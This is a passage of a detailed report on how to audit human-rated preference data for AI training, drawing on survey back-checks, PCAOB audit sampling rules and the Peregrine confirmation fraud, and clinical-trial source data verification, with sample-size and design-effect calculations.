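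About 30 of the checks separated good interviews from bad ones as well as all 141 did, though the models' predictions were off by about 7 percentage points on average with the best 30, compared with about 4 with the full set. The most useful check was the share of questions answered. Others near the top were the length of the interview, too many interviews in one place, whether the interviewer read out the consent form, and the share of the interviewer's attempts that succeeded. A script can calculate 15 of the 30, and the interviewing software produces two more. The other 13 need a person to listen to recordings or go through the logs.

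Cohen and Warner measured how well 30 checks predicted the project staff's decisions to cancel interviews. Staff had based those decisions partly on the same checks, and they also cancelled interviews for reasons other than invention, such as skipped questions or a missing consent statement. None of the checks involves calling the respondent, which Cohen and Warner describe as perhaps the most effective method and the most expensive. Their result is therefore more useful for choosing which respondents to call than for replacing the calls.

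The checks were about 16% less accurate when the models came from a different country. A developer could calculate similar measures, such as time per task and tasks per day, from a labelling platform's logs, but it would be wise to refit the model for each vendor.

### How many interviews to recheck, and what to ask

Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a nonprofit that runs surveys and trials in developing countries, sets out its current rules in *Backchecks*. It recommends rechecking at least 10% of interviews or 40 a week, whichever is more. Small surveys may need to recheck 15% to 20%, while large ones can recheck less than 10%. DeMatteis and colleagues give 5% to 15% as the usual range across survey organisations.

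The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so a fixed percentage is a strange rule if the aim is to estimate a rate. Checking 10% of the roughly 120,000 entries behind NVIDIA's preference dataset would mean about 12,000 checks, far more than an estimate needs. IPA uses its 10% rule because it wants to check every interviewer at least once a week, both to deter them from cutting corners and to let managers retrain people before the survey ends. A vendor that wants to deter its raters from cheating might sensibly adopt the same rule, while a buyer that only wants to estimate the share of invalid entries could check a few hundred.

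IPA's rules on independence address several of the problems at the Census Bureau. A separate, more experienced team does the back-checks, and its members never do ordinary interviews, choose the households or see the original answers. IPA draws the sample only after the interviews are complete. Interviewers know that checks will happen, but not which households or questions they will cover. IPA wants each check done within three days because it found in its own analyses that the time since the interview predicts disagreement between the two sets of answers better than anything else.

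IPA tests whether an interview took place by asking questions with stable answers, such as the respondent's age, who lives in the household, and whether a child went to school last year. If more than 10% of these answers differ from the original ones, it treats the interviewer's work as a serious concern. It generally leaves out preferences and rankings because people can honestly change their minds. Preference data consist almost entirely of such judgments, so if a rater repeats a comparison and picks the other answer, the reversal is poor evidence that somebody else made the original choice. Questions about the rater's work on the project as a whole are a better test.

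### How much five checks on one interviewer are worth

The Census Bureau checks five or eight interviews for each interviewer it selects. This saves effort, but if the first four interviews are all invented, the fifth probably is too, so checking it adds little information. The design effect measures how much information is lost this way.

Suppose an auditor draws k interviewers at random and checks m interviews from each, for a total of n = k × m. Each check scores 1 if the interview is invalid and 0 if it is valid. If a share p of all interviews is invalid, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two scores from the same interviewer. It is 0 if finding one invalid interview doesn't change the chance that another by the same interviewer is invalid, and 1 if each interviewer's work is either all valid or all invalid.

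The variance of one interviewer's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of which equals ρp(1 − p):

variance of the total = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The estimated invalid share adds up k of these totals and divides by n. Since the auditor drew the interviewers independently, their variances add up too, and dividing by n² gives

variance of the estimate = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

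The first bracket is the variance that n independent checks would have. The second is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. If the auditor checks 500 interviews by 100 interviewers, the checks give about as much precision as 500/3.4, or 147, independent checks. For an invalid share of 5%, the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. If all 500 checks found no invalid interviews, the upper bound on the invalid share would be about 3/147, or 2%, instead of 0.6%.

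The difficulty is that nobody knows ρ beforehand. A simple model helps to show what it depends on. Suppose some interviewers are completely honest and each of the others invents a share f of their interviews. The chance that an interview is invalid is p, and if it is, the chance that another by the same person is invalid is f. The covariance is therefore pf − p², and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives

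ρ = (f − p)/(1 − p).

If 5% of all interviews are invalid, a ρ of 0.6 means cheats invent about 62% of their interviews. The woman in the German refugee survey invented all of hers. Schwanhäuser and colleagues report that two other interviewers in that survey began inventing interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork, so f was lower for them.

However, Li and colleagues cite a Census Bureau study from the 1980s that found a very low correlation within interviewers, although it had only 205 confirmed cases and they consider its results tenuous. The ChatGPT histories of Prolific workers also suggest a low correlation. Their design effect was about 170 with an average of roughly 1,750 submissions per person, which implies a ρ of about 0.1. This estimate is rough because some workers had far more submissions than others.

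For 500 checks on 100 people, the range of possible values makes a large difference:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 147 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 |

The right value of ρ for preference data probably depends on the kind of invalid entry. If a tasker does all the work on a rented account, every entry is impersonated and ρ is close to 1. If raters use a chatbot only for occasional hard questions, ρ could be close to 0. An audit that covers both would need a separate design effect for each.

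When ρ, the correlation between entries from the same account, is high, checking more people is better than checking each person more thoroughly. With 100 accounts and a ρ of 0.6, going from one entry per account to five raises the equivalent number of independent checks from 100 to only 147, and further entries could never raise it above 167 (100/0.6). Checking one entry from each of 500 accounts would give the full 500, but the auditor would have to reach five times as many people. If the audit also oversamples suspicious accounts, the loss from unequal weights roughly multiplies the loss from clustering. A developer that can't estimate ρ can assume it is 1 and count each account as one check, however many entries it examines.

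## How financial auditors sample records and confirm them with outsiders

A company under audit keeps its own books and usually also tells the auditor how to reach its bank and customers. Survey agencies have an easier task because they choose the households themselves. An AI developer is closer to the auditor's position, because the vendor both delivers the judgements and holds the raters' phone numbers. Auditors protect themselves by deciding in advance how many faults they will accept in a sample and by questioning outsiders directly. The sampling is mostly arithmetic, but questioning outsiders is harder to get right. A futures broker in Iowa deceived two sets of auditors for years with forged letters and a rented post box.

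### The tolerable rate

Auditors of companies listed in the US follow *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They use sampling partly to test whether a company follows its own rules, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. The auditor draws payments at random and checks each one for the approval. Accountants call this attribute sampling because each item either has the attribute or lacks it. An item that lacks it is called a deviation. Checking whether an entry is valid is the same kind of test.

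The sample size depends on three numbers that the auditor chooses beforehand. The first is the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate the auditor would accept without changing the plan for the rest of the audit. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants strong assurance from this test alone, and 10% or more if other tests will back it up. The second is the expected rate, the auditor's estimate of the actual deviation rate. The third is the risk of wrongly accepting, the chance that the sample looks good enough when the true rate is above the tolerable rate. Auditors who want a low risk might set it at 5% to 10%.

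A developer shouldn't simply adopt the 5% tolerable rate. A payment without an approval may still be correct, so a 5% deviation rate normally means that fewer than 5% of the payments are wrong. A fabricated entry, however, is always an error. The rate a developer can tolerate depends on how much damage false ratings do to a reward model.

Auditors can also wrongly reject good records. The PCAOB treats this as a loss of efficiency, because an auditor who wrongly suspects a problem does more testing and ordinarily reaches the right answer, whereas nobody rechecks records that passed. That reasoning only partly fits human feedback, because if the contract lets the developer withhold payment after a failed audit, a wrong rejection costs the vendor money, and perhaps honest raters too. The contract should therefore provide for further checks before anyone loses pay.

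### How many checks must be clean

The smallest possible audit is one that passes only if every item is clean. Its size comes from the calculation behind the 3/n rule, turned round to give the number of checks. If T is the tolerable rate, n random items from data with exactly that rate should all come out clean at most 5% of the time:

(1 − T)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − T) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − T) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

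n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − T).

For a tolerable rate of 5%, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. For 1%, it is 298.1, so 299. (The 3/n rule rounds these to 60 and 300.) An auditor who accepts a 10% risk replaces the 0.05 with 0.10:

| Tolerable rate | Clean checks needed at 5% risk | Clean checks needed at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 |
| 2% | 149 | 114 |
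| 1% | 299 | 230 |

The PCAOB illustrates its rules with a sample of 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5%. The risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low if the auditor finds no deviations, but may be unacceptably high if the auditor finds two or more. The example doesn't cover finding exactly one, but that is already too many, because if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no more than one deviation about 19% of the time, well above the 5% to 10% range.

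One or two failures change the 95% upper bound considerably:

| Failures found | Upper bound from 60 checks | Upper bound from 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 2.1% |

One failure in 60 is an observed rate of 1.7%, which a vendor would naturally quote. The developer has to use the 7.7% upper limit, because a dataset with 7% invalid entries could have produced the same sample.

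In tests like this one, the PCAOB tells auditors to ordinarily count items they can't examine as deviations. Three unreachable raters out of 60 would raise the bound from 4.9% to 12.4%, even if the other 57 checks were clean. When auditors test amounts of money, they can leave missing items alone if the conclusion would be the same with all of them wrong. Similarly, a developer with a tolerable rate of 3%, 298 clean checks and two unreachable raters could stop phoning those two, because its bound would be 2.1% even if both counted as deviations.

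### Allowing for a few failures

An all-clean rule is cheap but harsh. Suppose 2% of a dataset is invalid and the developer would tolerate 5%. The data are good enough, yet 59 random checks come out clean only 30% of the time, so the audit would usually fail them. This is where the expected rate comes in. If the auditor expects some faults, the usual remedy is a larger sample with a few failures allowed:

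| Failures allowed | Checks needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a dataset with 2% invalid passes | Checks needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 913 |

The risk of accepting bad data is the same in every row of the 5% plan. The extra checks only reduce the risk of rejecting decent data, which would hurt the vendor and delay the developer. This takes more checks as the expected rate gets closer to the tolerable rate, and if the two are equal, no sample is large enough.

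The auditor has to pick a row before starting. An auditor who begins with 59 checks and, if one fails, draws another 34 to use the second row gives bad data two chances to pass. With a true failure rate of 5%, the data would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The difference is modest after one extension, but it grows if the developer keeps extending the sample until the data passes.

Evidence from elsewhere can shrink the sample. In an appendix, PCAOB offers a rough model for tests of amounts, in which the overall risk of missing a serious misstatement is a product:

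overall risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × test risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts contain a serious misstatement before any safeguards are applied. The second factor is the chance that the company's own safeguards miss it, the third is the chance that the auditor's broader comparisons miss it, and the fourth is the chance that the detailed tests miss it. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, assumes the worst about inherent risk (100%), and sets the second and third factors at 50% and 30%. The detailed tests can then have a 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, chance of missing a misstatement. With a tolerable rate of 5%, the clean-sample formula then requires 22 checks instead of 59.

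A vendor could fairly ask for similar credit for its identity checks and monitoring. But the 50% and 30% are judgements, and multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the vendor's identity check and the developer's phone call both rely on a phone number that an account seller entered, the seller can defeat both with one trick, and 22 checks are far too few.

### Drawing larger amounts more often

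Monetary-unit sampling draws dollars instead of invoices, so a $50,000 invoice is more likely to be selected than a $50 one. A sample that gave both the same chance would be of little use to an auditor who wants to know how much money is misstated. The method is a form of what the PCAOB calls sampling with probability proportional to size.

An auditor who wants to sample 60 dollars from a list of customers' debts totaling $1,000,000 draws one every $16,667 (1,000,000/60). The auditor picks a random starting point within the first gap, say the 5,000th dollar, then takes the 21,667th, the 38,334th and so on, and examines the invoice that contains each dollar. An invoice for $20,000 is certain to be selected because it is larger than the gap, while one for $200 has a 1.2% chance. If all 60 are correct, the clean-sample arithmetic applies to dollars, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence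 that less than about 5% of the total, or $50,000, is false.

Invoices can also be partly wrong. If the books show $1,000 but the customer owes only $600, 40% of the recorded amount is false, so the auditor counts the selected dollar as 0.4 of a failure. Each selected dollar represents $16,667, so this one adds $6,667 to the estimated overstatement.

The counterpart of a dollar in preference data is a unit of training weight. Developers don't always give every entry the same influence. They may repeat some entries several times during training, count expert judgements more heavily, or drop entries altogether. If entry i has weight wᵢ, the developer can draw it with probability

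wᵢ / (sum of all weights),

and the plain share of failures in the sample then estimates the invalid share of what the reward model learns from.

The percentage of entries that are invalid can differ greatly from the percentage of total weight they carry. For example, a dataset might contain 90,000 general entries with a weight of 1, of which 1% are invalid, and 10,000 expert entries with a weight of 9, of which 10% are invalid. Invalid entries would then make up 1,900 of the 100,000 entries, or 1.9%, but 9,900 of the total weight of 180,000, or 5.5%. An ordinary random sample of 300 would include about 30 expert entries, while a weighted sample would include about 150, so more of the checks would go to the entries where they are most useful.

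Even a simple cleaning rule gives entries unequal weights. NVIDIA's team used only the three judgements on each pair that agreed best, so any others had a weight of zero. If raters who copied a chatbot agreed with one another unusually well, this rule would keep their entries more often than honest ones, and the invalid share would be higher in the training data than in the data delivered.

Nominal weight is only a rough guide to influence, since one unusual comparison may change a reward model more than ten routine ones. A weighted audit also goes out of date if the developer changes the training mix. In both finance and AI training, weighted sampling misses anything that has no weight. An auditor who samples recorded debts will never find the ones the company left out, and a developer who samples the training set learns nothing about the entries it discarded, which matters if it brings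 them back later.

The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself, and to sample only from the rest. If the tolerable rate is 1% and a single account supplied 2% of the training weight, the developer should check that account rather than leave its selection to chance.

### The rules for asking an outsider

The arithmetic so far depends on each check giving the right answer. For bank balances and customers' debts, the standard check is a confirmation, in which the auditor writes to the bank or customer and asks for the true figure. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), which gives the PCAOB's reasons for its latest rules, American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939. The requirement followed a fraud at McKesson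 & Robbins, which had reported false customer debts and stocks of goods. Its auditors carried out other checks but did not ask the customers, and they missed the fraud.

The current rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor, not the company, must select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The auditor must also find someone who knows the answer, consider whether that person has a reason to lie, and check the address on the request. If a reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the sender to send it again directly. Under the old version of the rules, PCAOB inspectors found company staff sending or receiving confirmations in some audits.

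The PCAOB says auditors should be suspicious of replies that come from a different address than the one on the request, don't identify the sender, or include no trace of the original request.

An auditor confirming a bank balance can state the figure and ask the bank to agree, or send a blank form and ask the bank to fill it in. People sometimes agree to a figure without looking it up, so a blank form can give better evidence, though fewer people return it because it takes more effort. An auditor checking raters could likewise ask "Did you compare about 4,000 answers for us in March?" or "What did you work on in March, and roughly how much of it?" Someone who rented out a login can answer yes to the first question without knowing anything about the work.

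Auditors sometimes ask outsiders to reply only if the figure is wrong. The PCAOB no longer accepts such requests as sufficient evidence on their own, because people who don't reply may agree with the figure or may not have read the request. A developer that emailed its raters "Tell us if this isn't your work" would have the same problem, and the people most likely not to reply would include those who had sold their accounts.

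When no reply comes, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence. For cash, the auditor could view the balance on the bank's own secure website. For a customer's debt, the auditor could look for a later payment or the shipping documents. A developer could similarly check payment records or logs of tool use, and leave the entry unresolved if these are inconclusive. The PCAOB counts an answer given only orally as a nonresponse. That seems too strict for raters, since a video call, unlike a letter, shows who is answering, but a developer would be wise to get the main answers in writing too.

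Many banks now reply to auditors only through an electronic intermediary. The auditor has to check that the intermediary can prevent interception, and must not use it if the company under audit can override its controls, for instance through ownership or a contract. A developer that wanted to rely on Persona's identity checks for Scale AI would first need to know whether Scale AI could select or change the records before the developer saw them.

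### How Peregrine deceived its auditors

Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker, and the law required it to keep its customers' money separate from its own. It held part of that money in an account at a US Bank branch in Cedar Falls, Iowa, which its owner, Russell Wasendorf, controlled. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013) compares Peregrine's records with what the account really held:

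| Date | Balance in Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2010 | $207 million | under $10 million |
| 30 March 2011 | $218 million | under $10 million |
| 9 July 2012 | $225 million | about $5 million |

Two sets of auditors asked the bank to confirm the balance. One was Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, Peregrine's outside auditor. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) found that she let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and choose where to send it. They gave her the form and an envelope, and she mailed the form to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature and confirmed the false balance.

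The other auditors came from the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body. They mailed their own requests, which should have given them more control over the process. But they took the address from a letter that supposedly came from the bank, and mail sent there didn't reach the bank either. Roth (2012), the NFA's president, told the Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* that banks commonly use post boxes for such mail, so the address didn't look odd. Wasendorf had also forged bank statements, deposit slips and printouts of online balances, so the auditors couldn't expose one forgery by checking it against the other documents.

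According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) against US Bank, a real bank employee received the NFA's form in May 2011, filled in the true balance of $7.1 million, and returned it. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy of the form. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent that version to the NFA. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the second answer arrived a few days later, as a fax that appeared to come from the bank.

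The NFA now had two answers that differed by more than $211 million, and it accepted the later one. According to Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a futures broker's commentary on a review that the NFA had commissioned, the field supervisor never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's. The junior auditor who handled the form accepted the "corrected" copy without question and assumed that the supervisor would deal with the matter. Of the 23 NFA staff who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012, 18 had come straight from college. The review still judged the audits competent overall and the forgeries convincing, but convincing forgeries hardly excuse the failure in 2011, because the auditors had the genuine figure.

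The NFA began another examination in June 2012 and told Peregrine that it was switching to electronic confirmation. The request would go through a web-based service instead of the post, so the box in Cedar Falls would be useless. Wasendorf still had to authorise Peregrine's participation. As Roth tells it, he did so on Sunday 8 July, a week after receiving the form, and attempted suicide the next day. He left a note admitting the fraud. The NFA then sent Peregrine's staff to the bank and had them put the manager on the phone. The manager said that the balance was about $5 million and that the 2010 and 2011 figures had been similarly inflated.

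Wasendorf had misappropriated more than $215 million, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. The complaint against US Bank never went to trial. The CFTC's *Release Number 7116-15* (2015) announced a consent order under which the bank paid $18 million towards the customers' losses.

Brian Fox, who founded the confirmation service Confirmation.com, gave credit to the new channel, saying in Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) that Wasendorf knew "the gig was up" once he agreed to it. Fox was selling the product, but the timing supports his account. The NFA deserves less credit than its chairman claimed, because the review that Attain Alternatives quotes traces the change to Bank of America, which announced some time after 2008 that it would stop accepting paper confirmations. The better channel had therefore existed for years while auditors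 kept mailing their requests to the post office box.

A larger sample wouldn't have helped Peregrine's auditors, who repeatedly checked the account that mattered. They used the wrong procedure and failed to recognise what it turned up. The PCAOB classes both mistakes as nonsampling risk, since either can cause an auditor to miss a misstatement even after examining every item.

### Phone numbers from the vendor

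If a developer draws 300 entries at random, asks the vendor for the raters' phone numbers, and calls every rater itself, it repeats what the NFA did. Whoever controls the contact list can decide who answers the calls. That could be a vendor hiding its bad accounts or a trader who bought a profile and put his own number in it.

The harm depends on how many bad accounts list a contact who will falsely vouch for them. Suppose 10% of entries are impersonated, but four-fifths of those have such a contact. The checks can then expose only 2% of entries. An audit of 59 checks with a tolerable rate of 5% would pass this data about one time in 500 if the calls were reliable, but 30% of the time with the doctored list. More calls would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer, since 6,000 calls would give an estimate very close to 2%.

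Under the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian standard setter's guidance, auditors test the validity of some or all addresses before sending requests. According to the SEC notice, the company typically supplies the addresses, and some auditors compare them with those on the bank's or customer's own website. Ordinary raters don't have a public website, though a chemist or a lawyer may appear on a university page or a professional register. For everyone else, the developer's contract could require the company that pays the raters to give it contact details directly for the sampled accounts. If that company's customer has a different name from the account holder, the developer would know about the mismatch before calling anyone.

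The Peregrine case also suggests keeping the sample secret. The bank employee told Wasendorf about the form, which gave him time to prepare his version. A vendor that knows which 300 raters the developer will call could warn or coach them. The developer could hide the sample by asking for the details of 3,000 raters and calling 300, but it would then receive personal data about many people it never intends to contact. Bypassing the vendor is better if the contract allows it.

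When a rater tells the developer that they never worked on the project, the vendor may respond with an explanation and a new phone number. The correction may be honest, since people change phones and forget jobs, but the first answer should stand until the developer has confirmed the correction through its own channel. The NFA did not follow this rule in 2011, when it let a fax from an interested party overrule the bank's reply.

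An auditor who controls how a confirmation request is sent and returned can still get a false answer from the right person. US Bank gained nothing from the false confirmations, so reaching the real bank was enough. A rater who rents out a login for a share of the pay keeps earning as long as the arrangement lasts, and will answer on the correct number and show the correct passport. The SEC notice describes a similar risk in finance, where a customer who colludes with management may send the auditor a false confirmation. To detect rented accounts, a developer therefore has to rely less on the person's identity and more on whether they can describe the work without prompting.

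### Scattered errors and hidden fraud

A random sample of entries can include fraudulent ones even when they all come from a few sources. If 5% of entries are invalid, 59 independent draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the invalid entries come from a thousand raters or from one. The common complaint that audit sampling works for honest mistakes, which are spread throughout the records, but not for fraud, which is concentrated and concealed, is therefore only half right. Concentration is a problem when the auditor samples accounts and the fraud is in a few very busy ones, or when a single false item is worth a large amount. Weighting the draw by account activity or item value largely solves this.

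A small sample is unlikely to catch rare problems. If one stolen account produced 0.1% of the entries, 59 draws would have about a 6% chance of including any of its work. Missing it would hardly affect an estimate of the invalid share, because 0.1% is well below any rate the audit is testing. But a developer who wants to catch the thief would do better with targeted checks.

The cover-up is the serious part of the objection. The PCAOB's older answer is that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. After Peregrine, it is hard to believe that auditors achieve this in practice. Peregrine was not the last such case. The SEC notice cites a 2020 newspaper report that the auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, may have failed to confirm its supposed cash directly with a bank in Singapore.

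PCAOB's newer rules put more emphasis on how confirmations are sent and received. One commenter on the draft argued that checking addresses would not deter anyone determined to deceive an auditor. The Board replied that correct addresses are critically important to confirmation, which doesn't quite answer the point about deterrence, but an address check is still useful if it catches deception without deterring it. Comparing Wasendorf's box number with an address the bank had published would probably have exposed him years earlier.

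The PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at its implications than discovering an error. A single invalid entry among 300 raises the bound to 1.6% regardless of its cause. But if the entry came from a login that a dealer had sold, the dealer has presumably sold others, and the developer should look for accounts that share the dealer's proxies or payment details. The developer has to leave anything found in that search out of the random sample's count, or the estimated share will be too high.

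Auditors can spot some warning signs without sampling. Peregrine lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011, while Wasendorf put in over $69 million that was supposedly his own. Attain Alternatives reports that no auditor escalated this. The NFA's auditors also didn't realise that he was the only person at Peregrine who saw the bank statements.

After the collapse, the NFA moved away from sampling wherever it could. Roth told the Senate that the NFA would confirm every broker's customer accounts electronically within about a week. He also described a proposed rule that would give regulators view-only access to the balances at any time, so that software could compare them with the brokers' daily reports. Banks can show a balance at almost no cost, so there is no reason to check only a few. A developer could do the same with names by having the payment company match every account holder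 against its own customer records. The developer could then save its phone calls for finding out who did the work, which no bank or payment company can look up.

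## What clinical trials learned about the cost of checking data at source

Checking a clinical trial's data takes a lot of work because the data come from patients' files at dozens or hundreds of hospitals. For decades, drug companies paid people to travel to those hospitals and compare nearly every reported value with the files. An AI developer might consider checking preference data just as thoroughly, since a sample leaves most entries unchecked. Medical researchers have measured how much difference full checking makes and have run experiments in which some hospitals' data were checked much less.

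### Comparing the form with the patient's file

Hospital staff record a patient's treatment in the hospital's own files, which are the source data, then copy the items the trial needs into a case report form. In source data verification, the sponsor, which is the company or university responsible for the trial, sends a monitor to the hospital to compare the form with the source data and query any differences. This catches copying errors, such as a blood pressure of 140 typed as 104, but it can't show whether the nurse measured the pressure correctly.

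The rules never required sponsors to check all their data. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) traces the habit of doing so to several prominent frauds and a 1996 international guideline, which said on-site monitoring was generally needed. Visits became standard in industry trials, and many sponsors aimed to verify 100% of the data.

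Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, put the cost of such visits at up to 25% of a trial's total budget. That figure is a maximum from a 2009 survey of drug companies in Sweden, so the typical share may be much lower. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, found that two experienced data managers needed an average of 51 minutes per patient to fill in about four forms from the hospital's records. The managers could get only 90% of the records they asked for, so some cases stay unresolved even when the evidence is a file in a hospital.

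### How much of the data changed

Sheetz and colleagues worked for large drug companies and for Medidata, which sells software for running trials. They analysed 1,168 completed trials by 53 sponsors, using Medidata's log of every change to the electronic forms. Hospitals had corrected only 3.7% of the data after first entering them:

| What prompted the correction | Share of all data |
|---|---|
| Automatic queries from the software | 1.4% |
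| Source data verification | 1.1% |
| Other reviews, such as those by data managers and medical staff | 1.2% |

The software, which costs almost nothing per item, prompted more corrections than the monitors did. The 1.1% may overstate the monitors' contribution, because the team credited them with any correction made within a set period after a check, unless another query explained it. The figure varied by field, from 0.5% in trials of how the body processes a drug to 2.7% in cancer trials.

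A low correction rate doesn't prove that the data were nearly perfect, since the log doesn't include errors that the monitor overlooked. The analysis also couldn't separate important items from trivial ones. The drug companies had an interest in the result because they pay for the visits, and so did Medidata, because its software supports the alternatives.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analysed one trial's data with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most of the errors were random and didn't favour either treatment. Correcting them didn't change the main conclusions, though it affected one secondary analysis. Full verification failed to detect four ineligible patients.

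Visits were more useful for finding information missing from the form. Sheetz and colleagues found that hospitals recorded 7.5% of side effects and other adverse events within a day after a monitor checked the relevant visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Hospitals would have reported some of these events anyway, but a monitor reading the file may find an unreported event that software can't easily flag.

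The closest equivalent for preference data would be to compare the delivered rows with the labelling platform's logs. That would expose rows the vendor had garbled or added later, but not choices a rater had copied from a chatbot.

### Randomised comparisons of full and reduced checking

Finding few errors is a reason to check less, but it doesn't show that checking less is safe. *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 Cochrane review by Klatte and colleagues, found only eight studies that had compared monitoring methods while trials were under way.

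*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of ADAMON, the largest randomised comparison of full checking with a lighter, risk-based version. The researchers randomly assigned 213 hospitals in 11 academic trials to extensive or reduced monitoring. In the extensive group, monitors verified all the data for every patient. In the reduced group, the amount they checked depended on the trial's risk and on how well the hospital was doing. For medium-risk trials in this group, monitors still confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but they checked other key data for only 20% of patients, or 50% at hospitals with noticeable problems.

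Separate auditors, who didn't know which method a hospital had received, then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 hospitals. They looked for major problems with consent, eligibility, treatment, the measurement of results and the reporting of serious adverse events. They found at least one in 64.2% of patients in the extensive group and 59.2% in the reduced group. After accounting for differences between trials and hospitals, the results of the two methods were almost identical. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site, and even at the end of the 95% interval most favorable to it, it lowered the share of patients with a major problem by only 8.2 percentage points.

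Brosteanu and colleagues had expected problems in 5% to 10% of patients, fewer than they found, so a sceptic could say that they compared two methods that both failed. They blame much of the high rate on complicated trial rules, which more checking would not fix. They also left out high-risk trials, had no group without visits, and didn't test whether the problems changed any trial's results. Extensive monitoring did seem to help with the reporting of serious adverse events. Of the events that hospitals had failed to report on time, 18% were never reported in the extensive group, compared with 31% in the reduced group.

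OPTIMON, a similar French experiment, was less reassuring. Klatte reports that it randomised 83 hospitals in 22 studies, but 15 recruited too few patients, which left 759 patients at 68 hospitals. After monitoring, 40% of patients in the risk-based group still had a major problem, compared with 34% in the group with full checking. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a relative difference of up to 11%. Their estimate was 8%, but its upper limit was 22%, so they could not tell whether the cheaper method was good enough. Undetected eligibility problems were twice as common in the risk-based group (12% against 6%). Consent problems were less common (7% against 10%), perhaps because staff checked the signatures on consent forms remotely. Full checking cost 3.4 times as much in travel and monitors' time.

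Cochrane combined the two experiments and estimated that the risk of an uncorrected major problem is 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The best guess is that reduced checking makes almost no difference, but the evidence doesn't rule out a risk one-third higher.

### Choosing which hospitals to visit

A sponsor that visits fewer hospitals needs a way to choose them. Many academic trials use triggers, such as late forms, unanswered queries or unusual numbers of adverse events, much like the flags on a labelling platform. Stenning and colleagues tested this method in three large British cancer trials, in a study called TEMPER. They paired each of 42 hospitals that had set off triggers with one of similar size and experience that had set off few or none, then sent monitors to both.

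The monitors found a new major or critical problem at 37 of the 42 triggered hospitals (88%) and at 34 of the others (81%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems involved patients who hadn't signed a new consent form after a minor update. Without those, the figures were 86% and 60%, a clear difference. An independent committee had recommended this second analysis before anyone saw the results, so it deserves some weight. But even by that measure, a sponsor that visited only triggered hospitals would have missed serious problems at more than half of the rest.

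TEMPER tested whether triggers identify worse hospitals, so it couldn't show whether a trial that relies on triggers ends up with worse data. With 42 pairs, it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. Trial staff, who attended only the triggered visits, knew which visits were triggered, but the committee that reviewed the findings did not.

Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues had more success comparing hospitals statistically (*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, 2015). Klatte reports that monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 hospitals with high scores, but at only two of nine others that local teams had picked as likely to need a visit. The result is striking, but it comes from 21 hospitals in one trial.

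### Finding fraud from the office

All hospitals in a trial answer the same questions, so a statistician can compare them without visiting. A hospital might report blood pressures that vary too little, or far fewer side effects than the others. Someone who invents patients has to get all these patterns right at once. Source data verification is weak against such a person, because a doctor can write the same invented measurement in the patient's file and on the trial form. Baigent and colleagues concluded in a 2008 paper, cited by Sheetz and colleagues, that central statistics are better at detecting falsified data.

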